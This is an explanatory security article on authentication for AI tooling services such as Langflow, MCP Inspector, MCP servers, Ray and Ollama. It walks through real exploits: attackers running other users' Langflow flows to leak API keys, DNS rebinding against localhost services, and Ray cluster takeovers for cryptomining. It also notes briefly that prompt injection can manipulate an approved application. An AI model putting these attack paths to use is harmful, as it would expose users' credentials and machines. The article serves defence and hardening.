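Attackers have used a similar flaw, CVE-2026-55255. According to Forkast, Sysdig watched an attacker log in through auto-login on 25 June 2026, list the flows on the server and run other users' flows with a request to leak their API keys. These flows gave access to other customers' accounts, while code the attacker ran on the server gave access to the machine itself.

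### Why "only on localhost" is not authentication

Developers often skip authentication for a service that listens on localhost, meaning it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. This keeps out other machines but not the user's own browser, which runs code from every website the user visits.

Browsers restrict this code through the same-origin policy, which normally stops a page from one site reading a reply from another address unless that address allows it. But the page can often still send a request, and if the service runs code, the request alone may do the damage. An attacker can sometimes get round the restriction on reading too, through DNS rebinding. After the page has loaded, the attacker changes the site's name to point to the machine running the local service. Because the name is the same, the browser treats the service as part of the site.

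MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing Model Context Protocol servers, consists of a web page and a helper program on the developer's computer. The helper starts the server under test by running a command, and in versions before 0.14.1 it accepted requests without authentication. The security company Oligo showed that a hostile website could use a visiting developer's browser to send the helper a request that ran commands on the developer's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

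Since the fix released in June 2025, the helper creates a random token when it starts and rejects requests without it. It also checks the `Origin` header, which the browser uses to identify the site a request came from and which a web page cannot forge. The token is the stronger protection because programs outside the browser can forge the header but still need the token.

Langflow's default settings let any website send it requests with the user's credentials and read the replies, so IBM warns that a malicious page could have collected the year-long superuser token. Since version 142, Chrome has offered some protection by asking the user before a public website may contact a local address, though a user who doesn't understand the question may simply agree.

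### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source system for spreading Python work across many machines, and AI companies use it to train and run models. Anyone who could reach its job-submission interface could run code on the cluster without a login. Researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the record because Ray is designed to execute code and its documentation already told users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network.

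The reasoning behind this is sensible. Jobs in a Ray cluster are not strongly isolated from each other, so a login on the interface would not have protected one user from another. Security depended on the network around the cluster, which only the deployer could configure. Anyscale also worried that a weak login would encourage people to put clusters on the internet.

Many people exposed Ray clusters to the internet without requiring a login. In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over these clusters since at least September 2023, stealing passwords and using the processors to mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale, which makes Ray, denied that the missing login was a flaw. This probably made matters worse, because some security scanners did not warn about the disputed flaw. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside.

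In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign and reported more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, far above its earlier estimate of a few thousand. Around the same time, Ray 2.52 added token authentication, which was off by default but planned to be on by default in a later release.

Anyscale was right that a login cannot replace network isolation, but a login is easy to add and still works when someone misconfigures a firewall. The deployer's duty to isolate the network was therefore not a good reason to leave out the login. Langflow took a similar position for a time. Its *API keys and authentication*, the documentation for version 1.9, told users never to expose Langflow's ports directly to the internet and to turn auto-login off, but the software still turned it on by default.

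### Tokens for one service and a short time

Most services authenticate a caller with a bearer token, a piece of data that works for whoever holds it. Theft is the main risk, so the issuer should limit what a stolen token can do by recording in it which service it is for, when it expires and what its holder may do. The issuer should also sign the token so that nobody can change these details without detection.

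A token's lifetime makes a large difference when an attacker finds an old token in a log file. A ten-minute token will almost certainly have expired, but Langflow's 365-day token would probably still work for months. A short lifetime helps much less against an attacker who steals tokens as the service issues them.

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for servers that clients reach over the web. With OAuth, a user can allow one program to use another service without handing over a password. Suppose the chart assistant wants to run code on a separate MCP server. Under the revisions of the specification published in June and November 2025, the exchange works roughly like this:

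1. The assistant calls the server without a token. The server refuses and tells it which authorisation server to use.
2. The assistant sends the user there to log in and approve the request. It names the MCP server it wants to call.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that MCP server only. A further check, PKCE, ensures that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login.
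4. The assistant calls the MCP server again with the token. The server checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it.

The specification also forbids the MCP server from passing this token to another service. Otherwise, a malicious server could collect its users' tokens and use them elsewhere. If the code-execution server needs to call a database, it must get a separate token, which it can store with a credential broker.

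However, authorisation is optional in the protocol, and a server can implement it badly. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a function that listed the authentication modes in which callers needed a key. The list omitted the default mode, "none", so in some configurations Langflow treated a caller with no key as the superuser. According to the bulletin, this was an incomplete fix of an earlier problem. A safer function would refuse every caller unless a rule explicitly admitted them.

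### Identity for programs

OAuth suits requests that a person starts. In the chart assistant, the user-facing server also has to call the server that runs Python, with no person present to log in. The servers could share a password, but someone would then have to store it, replace it and keep it out of the code.

Mutual TLS avoids this. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate and showing that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the caller does the same. Neither private key crosses the network, so an attacker who records the traffic cannot impersonate either side.

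A caller can get its certificate through workload identity, in which the platform that starts a program also confirms the program's identity. The platform checks details such as which machine the program runs on and which service account it uses, then issues a certificate or token that lasts perhaps an hour and renews it automatically. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each program a name that other services can use in their access rules.

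The Python server can then accept code only from the chart assistant's own application server. Customers can't reach it directly, so a stranger who discovers its address still can't use it. However, this identifies the program making a request but not the person it is for. If an attacker takes over the application server, the Python server will accept the attacker's requests. Each job should therefore also carry a signed statement of which customer it is for, so that the Python server can open only that customer's files.

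### Stored code and rate limits

Many services don't need to accept code in a request. A public chatbot can run the flow its owner saved and accept only messages from visitors. Langflow's release notes for version 1.9 describe a setting that disables custom components. IBM's *Code Injection via Custom Component Endpoint with Authentication Bypass* describes a related fix, in which Langflow compares a component's code with known hashes before running it.

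The chart assistant can't store its programs in advance, because the model writes a new one for each question. But it can still use separate endpoints for questions and code. The public endpoint accepts a question and a spreadsheet, and only the application server can send Python to the internal endpoint. Customers can then influence the code only through the model. This is less restrictive than using stored code, but it prevents attacks like the one on Langflow's public flows.

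Rate limits cap how many requests a caller can make in a given time. They control costs and slow down an attacker who needs many attempts to find a prompt injection that works. They offer almost no protection against a flaw like CVE-2026-33017, which an attacker could exploit with a single request.

Even an endpoint that runs no code may need its own checks. IBM's *Unauthenticated Access to Private Flow Build Events and Cancellation in Langflow OSS* describes two such endpoints on Langflow's public route. Anyone with a job's identifier could watch the job's progress, including users' prompts and the model's replies, or cancel it, even for private flows.

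### Letting the caller check the endpoint

These controls protect the service from its callers. A caller who sends private data also needs to know which server is receiving it and what software that server runs. TLS shows that the server controls a particular web address, such as the chart company's, but not which software it runs. If the service runs in an enclave, the caller can check the software through remote attestation.

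The Python server could in turn require an attestation report from the application server and refuse to run code unless that server was running an approved version. This check is stricter than ordinary workload identity, because a modified application might keep its name and certificate but would have a different measurement. The check would not detect an attacker who manipulated the approved version through prompt injection.

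A service should use attestation only in addition to tokens and certificates, because of the unsolved problems with attested TLS and because an attestation report doesn't identify which customer is calling.

### How many servers are exposed?

Companies such as Censys and Shodan regularly contact every address on the internet and record the replies. Most counts of exposed servers come from searching these records for text that identifies a product. In April 2025, Sunkavally found more than 500 exposed Langflow servers using Censys. He believed that most of them had authentication turned on, so fewer were probably open through auto-login, but attackers could exploit CVE-2025-3248 whether or not authentication was on.

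In July 2025, the security company Knostic used Shodan to find 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. It contacted 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. Knostic did not call the tools, so the result doesn't show how many servers would have run a stranger's request. A server may also be public on purpose, for example to let people search documentation.

The largest count is for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported observing 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half advertised support for tool calling, a feature of the model that doesn't mean useful or dangerous tools were connected. The total covers every host seen during the period, so fewer were online at any one time.

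Such scans can overcount, because they may include honeypots like Sysdig's and may count one server several times if it has several addresses. They also miss every server behind a company's firewall, including those that an employee's browser could reach. They are more reliable for showing that exposure is common than for estimating how many machines an attacker could take over.

Changing the defaults should reduce the numbers more than another warning in the documentation would. Langflow has done this in stages. Its release notes record that version 1.10 removed the standard superuser password. Vaghela reports that official Docker images stopped logging users in automatically from version 1.11. In version 1.13, Langflow extended this to all its official packages and added an optional log of who tried to change which flow. Anyone who keeps an older version, or turns auto-login back on to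 avoid setting a password, gets none of this protection.
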